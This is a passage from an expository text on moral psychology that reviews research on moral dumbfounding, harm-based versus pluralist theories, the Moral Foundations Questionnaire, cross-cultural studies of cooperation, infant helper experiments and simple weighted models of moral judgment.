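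Haidt and Björklund later repeated the experiment with some participants doing a distracting task at the same time. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, this made participants more dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts or make them easier to persuade. McHugh and colleagues found further evidence in 2023 that such tasks affect dumbfounding. The verdict therefore doesn't seem to depend on effort spent finding reasons. This is a problem for the view that people reason their way to a verdict, but less of a problem for Gray's group, who think people perceive harm without effort. A distracted person might still perceive harm but have more trouble putting it into words.

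People may also be judging the siblings more than the act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants were dumbfounded more often when justifying their condemnation of a harmless but offensive act than of a harmful one. They were dumbfounded much less often when justifying their opinion of the person who did the harmless act, partly because such behaviour reveals a lot about someone. So some people who condemn an act without seeing a victim may be expressing distrust of the sort of person who would do it.

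### Whether people believe the story

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that participants had reasons all along. In their first study, 24 students read about the siblings and rated how believable they found four of the story's assurances.

| Assurance | Average believability (0–100) |
|---|---|
| They will keep it a secret | 83 |
| They will never do it again | 37 |
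| It will not harm their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

Every student rated at least one of the assurances 40 or lower. The students evidently didn't believe the researchers' stipulation that the siblings would be fine.

The second study followed the original interviews fairly closely. Of 28 students, 21 condemned the siblings, and none of the 19 who then heard the counterarguments changed their minds. They dropped most of their reasons, though, and 15 of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. These are the usual signs of dumbfounding, but none of the 21 could believe that the siblings' night would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out this inconsistency, most of the students explained that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume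 that no harm would follow.

Some of the reasons the students gave up didn't depend on anyone having been hurt, so the interviewer's objection didn't apply to them. Twelve students had said that the siblings *could* have harmed themselves emotionally. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still been reckless, and the same might be true of the siblings. Ten students had appealed to a rule, for example that incest is immoral in itself. Seven of these ten still said they were dumbfounded after hearing that nobody had been hurt.

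Beliefs about harm didn't match verdicts perfectly either. Five of the seven students who did not condemn the siblings also expected bad consequences of some kind. The two groups differed more on whether the relationship would suffer. Nineteen of the 21 who condemned the siblings thought it would, compared with one of the other seven.

In the third study, 53 students gave their verdict and, four weeks later, answered questions about their beliefs and principles. Only 14 of them both accepted that the siblings would not be harmed and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable if nobody is hurt. These were the only students with no apparent reason to object, but four of them had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one explained that he had only been describing the prevailing norm, and two changed an answer to remove the contradiction. The last kept his verdict and couldn't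 reconcile it with his other answers. Royzman and colleagues therefore estimate the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

This seriously challenges the original study, which was still the only direct evidence for dumbfounding in 2018, according to the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*. But the estimate is low partly because the researchers excluded everyone who had any reason to object. The samples were also small and consisted of American students, as in the original.

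Someone can condemn a harmless act without being dumbfounded. In the third study, 42% of the students thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. This rule gave them a reason to condemn the siblings without believing that anyone was harmed. Pluralists can count these students as evidence for their view.

The harm view has a partial answer, which is that concern about harm may explain why the students accept this principle. When the researchers asked those who held it to justify it, 71% mentioned bad consequences for people in general. But worrying about people in general isn't the same as seeing a victim in the siblings' case, and Pratt and colleagues found that perceived harm to society didn't predict how strongly people moralized poor health.

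The same group gave the flag story to 26 students. Only seven (27%) thought the woman did something morally wrong, and they mentioned respect for a national symbol and its history. That is very few people, but they gave their reasons freely, with no interviewer to discourage them from mentioning harm.

### Seeing a victim afterwards

People might condemn the siblings because they doubt that the two will be fine, or they might expect the siblings to suffer because they already condemn them. Gray's group accepts that the second also happens. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) describe dyadic completion, in which people who see one half of the moral dyad, a victim or a culprit, supply the other.

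John Harvey Kellogg, the doctor and breakfast cereal maker, wrote in the 19th century that lustful thoughts and unchaste acts destroy the body and ruin the soul. He probably disapproved of lust before he came to believe that it did this damage.

Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) asked people about acts such as having sex with a corpse and watching animals mate to become aroused. They wanted to know whether people see victims in such acts immediately or only think of them later to defend a judgment. Participants reported victims even when they had to answer quickly, which should have been difficult if they had to search for victims to justify themselves.

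As with Schein and Gray's response times, speed doesn't prove that the impression of harm comes first, because completion may also be quick. A person could feel at once that sex with a corpse is wrong and, a moment later, that it must hurt someone. Royzman and colleagues accept that the students in their second study may have inferred harm from wrongness in this way. They think the beliefs were sincere and, whatever their source, gave the students a reason to object. That is enough to undermine dumbfounding, but the harm view requires that people perceive harm before wrongness, at least some of the time.

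Gray's group replies that perceived harm and moral judgment influence and strengthen each other. People learn that some acts are wrong by seeing or hearing about the harm they do, and they come to see harm in other acts because parents or preachers call them wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a child can learn directly that an act is wrong and only later see harm in it, the child's first judgment didn't rest on perceived harm.

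Believers' testimony can't settle whether they perceive harm before or after they judge something wrong, either. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, members of Gray's group recall a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked them for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. The researchers rightly treat this as an anecdote, because people often don't know where their moral judgments come from.

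Studies that compare harm with disgust also disagree. In Royzman's third study, doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted condemnation, and disgust no longer predicted it once the researchers took those doubts into account. In Piazza and colleagues' experiments, impurity predicted how wrong people thought consensual incest was, but harm did not. One reason may be that Piazza's group asked about pain and wellbeing, while Royzman's group asked specifically about damage to the bond between brother and sister, which a general question about pain could easily fail to measure.

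### The many meanings of purity

Pluralists often classify incest, sex with a dead chicken and eating the family dog as violations of purity. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how psychologists used the term "purity" between 1990 and 2019. Three articles used it in their titles or abstracts in the first half of this period, compared with 215 in the second half. The review found about nine meanings, from respecting God to not eating disgusting things. The acts that researchers had counted as purity violations included selling one's soul, pouring urine over oneself, keeping an untidy home and deliberately wearing clothes that don't match.

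The reviewers think the meanings vary so much because psychologists define purity by the absence of obvious harm to another person. A category defined this way can contain almost anything, just as the things that aren't cats include planes and odd numbers. The reviewers call purity a "contra-chimera", a mixture of unlike parts that stands in contrast to something else.

They find strong evidence that purity is important in how people talk about morality, and ambiguous evidence that concern with it varies between cultures. They see little evidence that it is one coherent thing and no good evidence that a separate mental mechanism produces judgments about it. In their view, people who talk about purity are drawing on their culture's ideas of harm.

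The historical part of the review suggests a further difficulty for pluralists. An impression of impurity isn't always a moral appraisal, and they have to explain when it becomes one. In the Old Testament, for example, a woman becomes impure by giving birth, and a ritual bath removes the impurity, but nobody thinks she has done wrong.

The review is a good reason not to treat "purity" as a single basic perception without further argument. But it mostly shows that psychologists have used the word loosely. Even if the category is discarded, one of the nine meanings, such as contamination of the body, may refer to a perception that affects verdicts.

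Defenders of moral foundations theory made a similar complaint about harm some years earlier, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that accuses Gray's group of a "bait-and-switch". They argue that the evidence supports only a weak claim, in which "harm" covers damage of any kind, including damage to groups, institutions and the spirit. They also deny that their theory needs separate mental modules, saying it requires only that people be prepared from birth to moralize certain kinds of concern.

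Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) also agreed with Gray that perceptions of minds are central to moral judgment but rejected his more controversial claims. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, doubted that such a simple template could explain everything psychologists had found.

If purity is too broad a category because it covers both God and untidiness, the same objection may apply to harm if it covers both a broken arm and a polluted soul. Gray's group can reply that all harms share a structure, in which an agent damages a patient, whereas purity violations do not. This is a real advantage, but it helps only if people perceive that structure in the disputed cases. Researchers can check whether they do by looking at intention.

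### Accidental poisoning and accidental incest

Young and Saxe (2011) found that intention matters much more to judgments of poisoning than to judgments of incest. Their participants thought it less wrong to serve peanuts to a cousin without knowing about the cousin's allergy than to have sex with a long-lost sibling without knowing about the relationship. When the agent knew, poisoning seemed as bad as incest or worse. If people perceive every wrong as dyadic harm, in which the agent acts intentionally, then taking away the intention should make any wrong seem much less bad, including incest.

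In *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, Sweetman and Newman (2020) repeated one of these experiments. They chose it partly because it had only 80 participants, and small samples tend to exaggerate effects. They recruited 400 people and announced their methods and analyses in advance. Each participant read one of four stories, in which Sam either poisons a cousin or commits incest, knowingly or unknowingly. Participants then rated how morally wrong Sam's action was from 1 to 7.

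Ignorance made both acts seem less wrong, but it made much more difference to the poisoning. The size of this contrast, measured by partial eta squared, was 0.07 in the original experiment and 0.11 in the replication (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16). Partial eta squared is the proportion of the variation in the ratings that an effect explains, after excluding the variation that other factors explain. Everyone answered the same question, so the result can't be due to the differences in wording that Malle warns about.

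The effect is therefore reliable, at least for these two acts, but its cause is less clear. Sweetman and Newman point out that stories about purity tend to be stranger and less severe than stories about harm. A strange story might make readers pay less attention to what Sam knew. Sweetman and Newman also used only one story of each kind. Chakroff and colleagues (2016) had already found the same contrast with 24 stories of each kind, so it probably isn't due to the specific details about peanuts or long-lost siblings. But using more stories doesn't rule out strangeness as the cause if the impure ones are all strange.

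Dungan and Young, in *Understanding the adaptive functions of morality from a cognitive psychological perspective*, suggest that rules about harm protect other people, while rules about purity protect oneself. We need to know what others intend to predict how they will treat us. But if we touch something that pollutes us, we need to get clean whether or not we meant to touch it.

They tested this by varying whom an act affected. Participants saw cutting oneself or splashing oneself with urine as impure, and doing the same to somebody else as harmful. Intention also mattered less for acts done to oneself, whether they involved a knife or urine. In another experiment, participants judged harmful acts more harshly when outsiders committed them, but impure acts more harshly when members of their own group did.

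These results support the pluralists' claim that people don't judge all wrongs in the same way. But they support moral foundations theory less than they may seem to, because the judgments differ according to whom the act affects, not whether it is harmful or impure. Incest is also an awkward example of a self-directed act, since it involves two people.

The harm view can explain why people condemn accidental incest at all, because they may expect the siblings to be distressed when they find out. But that distress is harm in the narrow sense, and the cousin with the allergy suffers too. To explain why ignorance excuses harming the cousin so much more than it excuses incest, Gray's group has to appeal to something besides the template, such as the strangeness of the story.

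### What a decisive experiment would hold constant

Researchers can't settle this question just by measuring perceived harm and adjusting for it statistically, because people's ratings of harm, like their ratings of intention, may reflect a moral judgment they have already made. In that case, disgust could cause the judgment but appear to have little effect once researchers adjusted for harm.

The experiment would have to vary the harm itself, in a way that participants believe. Telling them that everything turned out well doesn't work. A better story might be about a brother and sister in their seventies, both widowed and without other family, who sleep together once. They live for another ten years, and their diaries show that they stayed close and never regretted it. In a second version, the diaries would describe years of misery. Two more versions would repeat these outcomes with old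 friends instead of siblings. To deal with the objection about recklessness, the researchers would also have to ask participants how risky the decision had seemed at the time.

If participants believe the happy diaries and see no great risk, the harm view predicts that they will condemn the siblings hardly more than the friends. Pluralists would expect a clear difference to remain. Half the participants should answer the questions about harm before giving a verdict, and some should only answer those questions or only give a verdict, so that researchers can tell whether one answer affects the other.

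A test of intention would need many pairs of stories in which the harmful act and the impure act are equally strange, equally severe when deliberate, and directed at the same person. For example, a host might unknowingly serve a guest either food that makes him ill for a day or food that his religion forbids. This comparison is still flawed because a devout guest may believe that the forbidden food damages his soul, and participants who share his faith would see harm in both meals.

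## Are the proposed dimensions distinct, and do all cultures share them?

Even if people condemn some acts without seeing any harm in them, pluralists may have divided moral concerns incorrectly. Loyalty and authority might be one concern, and purity might be several. Psychologists have looked for these divisions in questionnaire answers and brain scans, and for the same concerns in other societies.

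### Which answers go together

Factor analysis identifies answers that rise and fall together from one person to the next. For *Morality beyond the WEIRD*, Atari and colleagues asked 3,902 people in 19 countries how well various statements described them. The table paraphrases four of the statements.

| Statement | Equality factor | Proportionality factor |
|---|---|---|
| The world would be better if everybody earned the same | 0.88 | 0.00 |
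| Equal incomes would reduce society's problems | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Harder workers should end up richer | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| In a fair society, hard workers live better | 0.04 | 0.72 |

People who agreed with one statement about equal incomes usually agreed with the other, so the method attributes both answers to a single underlying variable, called a factor. The numbers are loadings, which measure how strongly each answer is related to each factor. Views on equal incomes were only weakly related to views on hard work, so explaining these four answers takes two factors, which the researchers then name.

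The number of factors depends on the questions asked. Without the two statements about hard work, a second factor would have nothing to explain. If the researchers had added ten statements about kicking dogs, caging turkeys and testing drugs on mice, kindness to animals might have become a factor of its own. People also have to disagree for a factor to appear, because answers that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Factor analysis can therefore show that two concerns vary separately, but not that a list of concerns is complete.

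### Five factors, or three, or seven

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with a moral statement. To test the theory, researchers usually assume that each answer depends only on the foundation its item is meant to measure, and calculate how well this model reproduces the observed correlations between answers. They then compare it with simpler models. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a test of Dutch translations, compares it with models that have one factor, two factors (concern for individuals and concern for the group), and three factors that match Shweder's autonomy, community and divinity.

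Researchers commonly use two measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the answers are unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining error, so lower is better, and many researchers accept values up to about 0.08. *Correction* (Zakharin and Bates, 2024), a revised table for an earlier paper, lists 19 tests of the questionnaire. The first four rows below come from that list, and the last is for the revised questionnaire by Atari and colleagues.

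| Sample | Participants | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 26,014 | 0.824 | 0.048 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | 0.829 | 0.063 |
| Finland, national sample | 874 | 0.749 | 0.078 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | 0.681 | 0.068 |
| Revised questionnaire, 19 countries | 3,902 | 0.896 | 0.052 |

Of the 15 tests that used all 30 items, only one reached a CFI of 0.90, and its best model had seven factors. Three other tests on the list reached 0.93 or 0.94, but they used a version with only 15 items. The RMSEA values are mostly acceptable. CFI and RMSEA can disagree in this way when answers are only weakly correlated, which seems to be part of the problem here. Answers about care and fairness are often too weakly correlated to form reliable scales, especially outside the West.

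The correlations between foundations also suggest that the questionnaire may measure two broad concerns instead of five. In data from 262,629 Americans, care and fairness were correlated, as were loyalty, authority and purity, but the two groups were almost unrelated. Harper and Rhodes (2021) failed to reproduce the five factors in a British study and suggested that compassion and traditionalism might explain the answers.

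Other critics want more factors. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, used data from 11,496 people to build a model with seven foundations. They kept care and fairness unchanged, split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, separated purity from sanctity, and narrowed authority to a concern with hierarchy. They also had to add a general factor, which may partly reflect some people's tendency to agree with any statement they read. The critics agree that the 30 items don't support five foundations well, but disagree about what should replace them.

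### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues suspected that the questionnaire was flawed as well as the theory. They wrote 116 new statements and cut them to 50 after trials in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then tested those 50 in 19 other countries, with about 205 people in each, and kept 36, six for each of six foundations.

When the model allowed every answer to depend partly on all six factors, the fit was excellent, with a CFI of 0.979. In the stricter test shown in the table, the CFI was 0.896, which is better than nearly all the results for the original but just short of the usual standard. Even this figure may overstate the fit, because the researchers dropped 14 statements that were associated with more than one factor and then measured the fit of the remaining 36 on the same people's answers.

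The split between equality and proportionality is the best supported. The correlation between them averaged only 0.21 across countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Whether a Belgian wants equal incomes therefore barely predicts whether that person thinks Georgie and Pitt's hard work should have earned them new contracts.

Of the proposed dimensions, purity has the weakest support. The statements that load highest on it praise chastity (0.84) and virginity before marriage (0.79). A statement that the body is like a temple loads only 0.21 on purity and 0.37 on authority, and one about natural medicines loads 0.25 on purity. The factor seems to reflect attitudes to sex much more than a general sense of contamination, which supports Gray and colleagues' complaint that psychologists use "purity" for many different things.

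Purity scores are also hard to compare between countries. A comparison is only meaningful if people with the same underlying concern would give the same answers everywhere. By one common standard, no more than 25% of the relevant values in the model should differ between populations. For one set of these values, the share was 5.3% for care, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity. Of all the foundations, purity also showed the largest rise in scores with a country's cultural distance from the United States, but some of that rise may come from how people understood the statements.

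The way people answer surveys may affect scores on the other foundations as well. Egyptians had the highest average on five of the six, and Japanese participants had the lowest on five. Egyptians may care more about almost everything moral, or people in some countries may avoid the ends of a rating scale. It is safer to compare foundations within a country. In New Zealand, the average was 3.84 out of 5 for care and 3.22 for loyalty. In Egypt, the two were about equal, at 4.38 and 4.42.

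In 16 of the 19 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had two, and in Peru, unlike the other two, equality clustered with purity. The American division between concern for individuals and concern for the group is therefore not universal. The foundations could still be distinct where they form a single cluster, just as height and weight are related but distinct. A traditional upbringing, for example, could teach people to value care, loyalty and chastity together, though a monist might see the single clusters as a sign of one underlying concern.

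According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), the researchers acknowledge as a limitation that everyone in these samples was educated enough to complete an online survey.

### Reading the foundations from brain scans

Questionnaires record the values that people endorse in general, whereas brain scans taken while people judge particular acts come closer to measuring moral perceptions. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Hopp and colleagues scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of moral violations and breaches of social convention.

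The researchers used decoding, in which a computer program learns from some of the scans which patterns of activity accompany each kind of violation, then classifies scans it hasn't processed before. If it does better than chance, the patterns carry information about the kind of violation. Hopp and colleagues could tell the foundations apart this way, using patterns spread widely over the cortex. But moral violations of every kind also engaged areas that people use when they think about other minds. The participants' politics affected the responses too.

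Wasserman and colleagues (2017), in *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*, looked for stories that produced similar patterns of brain activity. Stories about harmful acts produced similar patterns in one region, and stories about impure acts did so in another, while a network similar to the one for thinking about minds responded alike to both. Physical and psychological harms produced similar patterns in the same region. Impure acts involving disease produced similar patterns in one region, and those involving sex did so in another, which is further evidence that purity is not a single thing.

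Successful decoding shows that people's brains respond differently to different kinds of violation, but not that each kind has its own mechanism for producing verdicts. The responses could differ because of the stories' subject matter, since stories about treason mention countries and enemies, while stories about incest mention families and bodies. A program could presumably also learn to tell whether someone was reading about dogs or trains, but that wouldn't show that the mind has a special mechanism for judging trains. The shared areas don't support monism either, since people may consider what an agent was thinking whether the act strikes them as cruel, unfair or disloyal.

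A stricter test would be to train the program on some topics and try it on others. If it learned to recognize disloyalty from stories about sports teams and could then detect disloyalty in stories about marriages and firms, the signal would be harder to attribute to the topic. Researchers would still need to show that the signal affects the verdict rather than merely accompanying it.

### Three claims about culture

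People who call a moral concern universal may mean that it exists in every society, that it carries the same weight in every society, or that it is innate. The first can be true without the other two. People everywhere might think it bad to repay hard work as Mark repaid Georgie and Pitt, but disagree about how much this counts against an owner's right to run his firm. A concern could also exist everywhere without being innate, just as every known society uses fire even though people have to learn how to light one.

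In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether the proposed dimensions exist across cultures. They studied 60 societies from an archive of ethnographies, chosen to represent the world's regions and to be as independent of one another as possible. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year and knew the language. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and looked for signs that people considered any of the seven kinds of cooperation on Curry's list good or bad.

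They found 962 such signs, and 961 were positive. The exception was among the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others, though seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as respecting property. But the evidence was incomplete. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven rules, and evidence for fairness turned up in just nine societies.

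Some of these gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down rather than missing rules, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to have more of the rules. The coding of fairness was also unusually strict, since a resource had to be divided in a way that settled or prevented a dispute. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, counted sharing in general, so agreement with the other two coders was initially only 0.14 for fairness, compared with 0.75 for property, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

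The positive results are also open to question, because the instructions allowed coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Such phrases already sound favourable in English, and ethnographers may have chosen them without asking what local people thought. The study is good evidence that none of these societies generally despises helping relatives or returning favours, but weaker evidence that people everywhere see these acts as specifically moral.

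### Counting moral words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words. For each of Curry's seven rules, they listed words for keeping it and words for breaking it. For example, "give-and-take" counts towards reciprocity, and "cowardly" towards the vice opposed to heroism. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each rule.

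| Rule | Coded by hand, 60 societies | Estimated from words, same 60 | Estimated from words, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The bravery figures aren't strictly comparable, because the word lists include generosity. But the word counts clearly overestimate how often most of the rules appear. Of the paragraphs people had already coded, 138 showed that helping family was considered good. The computer correctly flagged 110 of these, but it also flagged 469 others. A paragraph can mention brothers and clans without describing any duties to them. Agreement with the hand coding, on the same scale from chance to perfect, was between 0.08 and 0.25.

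Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate. They argue that the error should be about the same in the other societies, so the rules are probably about as common there as in the original 60. Their argument is plausible because the proportions of moral words were similar, but it relies on the first study more than it independently confirms it.

The new material also includes awkward cases for the theory. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Their heroes are healers. Several peoples admire daring thefts. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between rules, as when courage outweighs respect for property. This explains the thefts well but fits the !Kung less well, unless keeping the peace has displaced bravery altogether. The theory accepts that people may condemn one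 kind of cooperation when it gets in the way of a greater one, so a critic would want to know in advance which exceptions it rules out.

In a comment published with the study of 60 societies, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that showing morality is cooperation requires evidence that people moralize nothing else, as well as evidence that they approve of cooperating everywhere. He thinks people plainly do moralize other things. They care how others treat the dead, and they are outraged by a man who has sex with a pig, for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. The study looked only for seven rules, so it couldn't reveal any others. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead tries to derive the categories from traditional lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment.

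### How much intentions count

The ethnographic coding recorded only whether a rule was present. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently, with family coming before the group in some and after it in others, but they couldn't measure this. To compare how much weight societies give each rule, researchers have to ask people in different places to judge the same cases.

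In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), Barrett and colleagues asked people in ten societies about acts such as battery, theft and poisoning a well, and varied whether the agent had acted on purpose. Eight of the societies were small-scale communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and two were Western. People in all ten took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but how much they did so, and for which kinds of act, varied greatly.

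*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes research in Fiji by McNamara and colleagues that suggests one reason. Some societies have norms against speculating about other people's thoughts. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harms more severely than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. But when the researchers first drew participants' attention to thoughts instead of actions, the Yasawans' judgments changed more than those of the other groups. The Yasawans could evidently consider intentions but were less inclined to do so by default.

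In Cushman's experiments, beliefs and desires accounted for most of the variation in judgments of wrongness, and Gray's template includes an intentional agent. Both theories may describe mental states that people everywhere can perceive, but may overestimate how much those states affect moral judgments outside industrial societies. Similarly, people in 42 countries ranked the trolley cases in the same order but differed in how readily they accepted a sacrifice.

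### Infants and helpers

Evidence about innateness has to come from elsewhere, and much of it comes from infants, who have had little time to learn. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Offered the second and third characters, most infants reached for the helper. In a 2011 version, one puppet helped another open a box and a third got in the way, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper.

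Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to repeat the result with the box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill version with detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

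The largest test is *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Lucca and colleagues, who announced their methods in advance and ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories. They analyzed results from 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of the infants who saw characters help or hinder another character, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object with no face or goals, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

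This is strong evidence that the hill experiment doesn't reveal a preference for helpers at that age, and it removes one of the best-known arguments for an innate moral sense. It doesn't show that infants are indifferent to helping. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of ten years of such joint projects, concludes that larger samples alone can't overcome the limits of current methods. Each infant reaches only once, so reaching is a crude measure. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked longer at the helper in a scene with a ball.

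Even if infants reliably preferred a helpful character, that wouldn't show that they were making a moral judgment, because they might like the character without thinking that the other one did anything wrong. A failure to find the preference wouldn't rule out an innate basis either, since some innate traits, such as teeth, usually appear after birth.

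## How well a few weighted features predict moral judgments

If moral intuitions can be reduced to a few basic perceptions, whether innate or learned, those perceptions should predict people's moral judgments. The simplest test is a model that scores each feature of a case and combines the scores.

### Three invented weights

The model multiplies each score by a feature weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts. It adds up the results, along with a constant for people's general readiness to condemn. A formula like the one for universalization then turns the sum, S, into the probability that someone will call the act wrong:

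P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

A sum of 0 gives 50%, and larger sums give higher probabilities.

All the scores and weights in the following example are invented. Suppose we score Mark's decision from 0 to 1 on harm, unfairness and choice (whether Mark decided on the outcome). The weights are 2, 3 and 1, and the constant is −3. When Mark drops his two best workers for a small profit, harm is 0.5, unfairness 0.8 and choice 1:

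S = (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.8) + (1 × 1) − 3 = 1.4

The model therefore predicts that 80% of people will call the decision wrong. If he drops his least experienced workers to save a struggling firm, unfairness falls to 0.2, the sum falls to −0.4, and the prediction falls to 40%.

The model does badly when faulty software lets the contracts lapse while Mark is in hospital. Choice falls to 0, but harm and unfairness stay the same, so the sum is 0.4. The model predicts that 60% of people will say Mark acted wrongly, although he did nothing.

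One solution is to add an interaction, a term that multiplies two scores. Suppose unfairness counts mostly when somebody chose it. We can lower the weight of unfairness from 3 to 1 and add 2 × unfairness × choice.

| Version | Sum without interaction | Prediction | Sum with interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark drops his best workers | 1.4 | 80% | 1.4 | 80% |
| Mark drops his least experienced workers | −0.4 | 40% | −0.4 | 40% |
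| The software drops his best workers | 0.4 | 60% | −1.2 | 23% |
| The software drops his least experienced workers | −1.4 | 20% | −1.8 | 14% |

With the interaction, the model no longer predicts that most people will condemn Mark for the software fault, and its predictions about his own decisions stay the same.

A model without an interaction could also get the first three cases right. If we raise the weight of choice to 3 and lower the constant to −5, the sums are 1.4, −0.4 and −1.6. But in this model unfairness adds as much to the sum when the software is at fault as when Mark decides, whereas in the interaction model it adds only a third as much when the software is at fault. To find out which model is right, researchers need to test the fourth case too, and in general every combination of the features.

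A model of moral judgment soon becomes impractical if it lets every combination of features have its own effect. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Someone may love both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes but find them disgusting together, so rating each ingredient separately isn't enough. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion possible salads, and imagining them all, at one per second, would take about 34 years. Thirty moral features would pose the same problem, so researchers have to assume that most combinations don't matter.

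### How good a prediction can be

No model can predict every answer if people disagree about the same case. If 60% of them condemn an act and 40% don't, the best possible guess about a random person is right 60% of the time. We should therefore compare a model's accuracy with this ceiling rather than with 100%.

The experiments with electric shocks, which Yu and colleagues describe, use one of the simplest models. It has two features, the extra money a person can earn (Δm) and the extra shocks somebody receives as a result (Δs). The value of the more harmful option is:

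V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

The parameter κ measures how much a person dislikes causing pain. An option that brings 10 more units of money and 5 more shocks has a value of 1 for someone with a κ of 0.6, who will probably take it, and −0.5 for someone with a κ of 0.7, who probably won't. On average, participants' choices implied a higher κ when a stranger received the shocks than when they received the shocks themselves.

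The same two features predicted blame when participants judged other people's choices. They blamed someone more when the choice caused more shocks, and less when it earned that person more money. A larger gain apparently makes the harm somewhat more excusable. If this holds outside the laboratory, Mark's critics may object partly because his extra profit was so small. How much pain and profit affected blame also depended on how much participants themselves disliked causing pain, so a single set of weights doesn't fit everyone.

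### Agents, deeds and consequences

*Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) tested the agent-deed-consequence model. According to this model, people quickly judge the agent's character and intentions, the deed, and its consequences as good or bad, then combine the three judgments. For example, people may excuse a bad outcome if a good person did the right thing. The three features match the main concerns of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, respectively.

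The researchers began with seven stories and kept two. They dropped one because experts found it implausible, two because readers found them unclear, and two because changing the details didn't affect readers' impressions as planned. In the first story they kept, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. He has been either loyal to his wife or cheating on her, and he either tells her what the doctor said or lies. In the end, either he is healthy, or he is ill and his wife has symptoms. In the second story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants to protect either the passengers or the jewels, and either calms the thief or cripples him. The passengers and pilot then either survive or die.

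In the first experiment, 525 people rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. In the second, 786 people read one version of each story and rated from 1 to 10 how morally acceptable the man's action was. The table gives the second experiment's average ratings, calculated from the published regression results.

| Agent | Deed | Syphilis: both ill | Syphilis: healthy | Plane: all die | Plane: all survive |
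|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Good | Bad | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Bad | Good | 4.7 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Good | Good | 8.1 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.2 |

All three inputs affected the ratings, and they interacted. When the couple fell ill, the husband's loyalty made no difference if he had lied, but it raised the rating by more than three points if he had told the truth. Dubljević and colleagues suggest that an honest act seems better when it fits the man's character. The plane story didn't show this pattern; a good deed mattered less when everyone survived than when everyone died.

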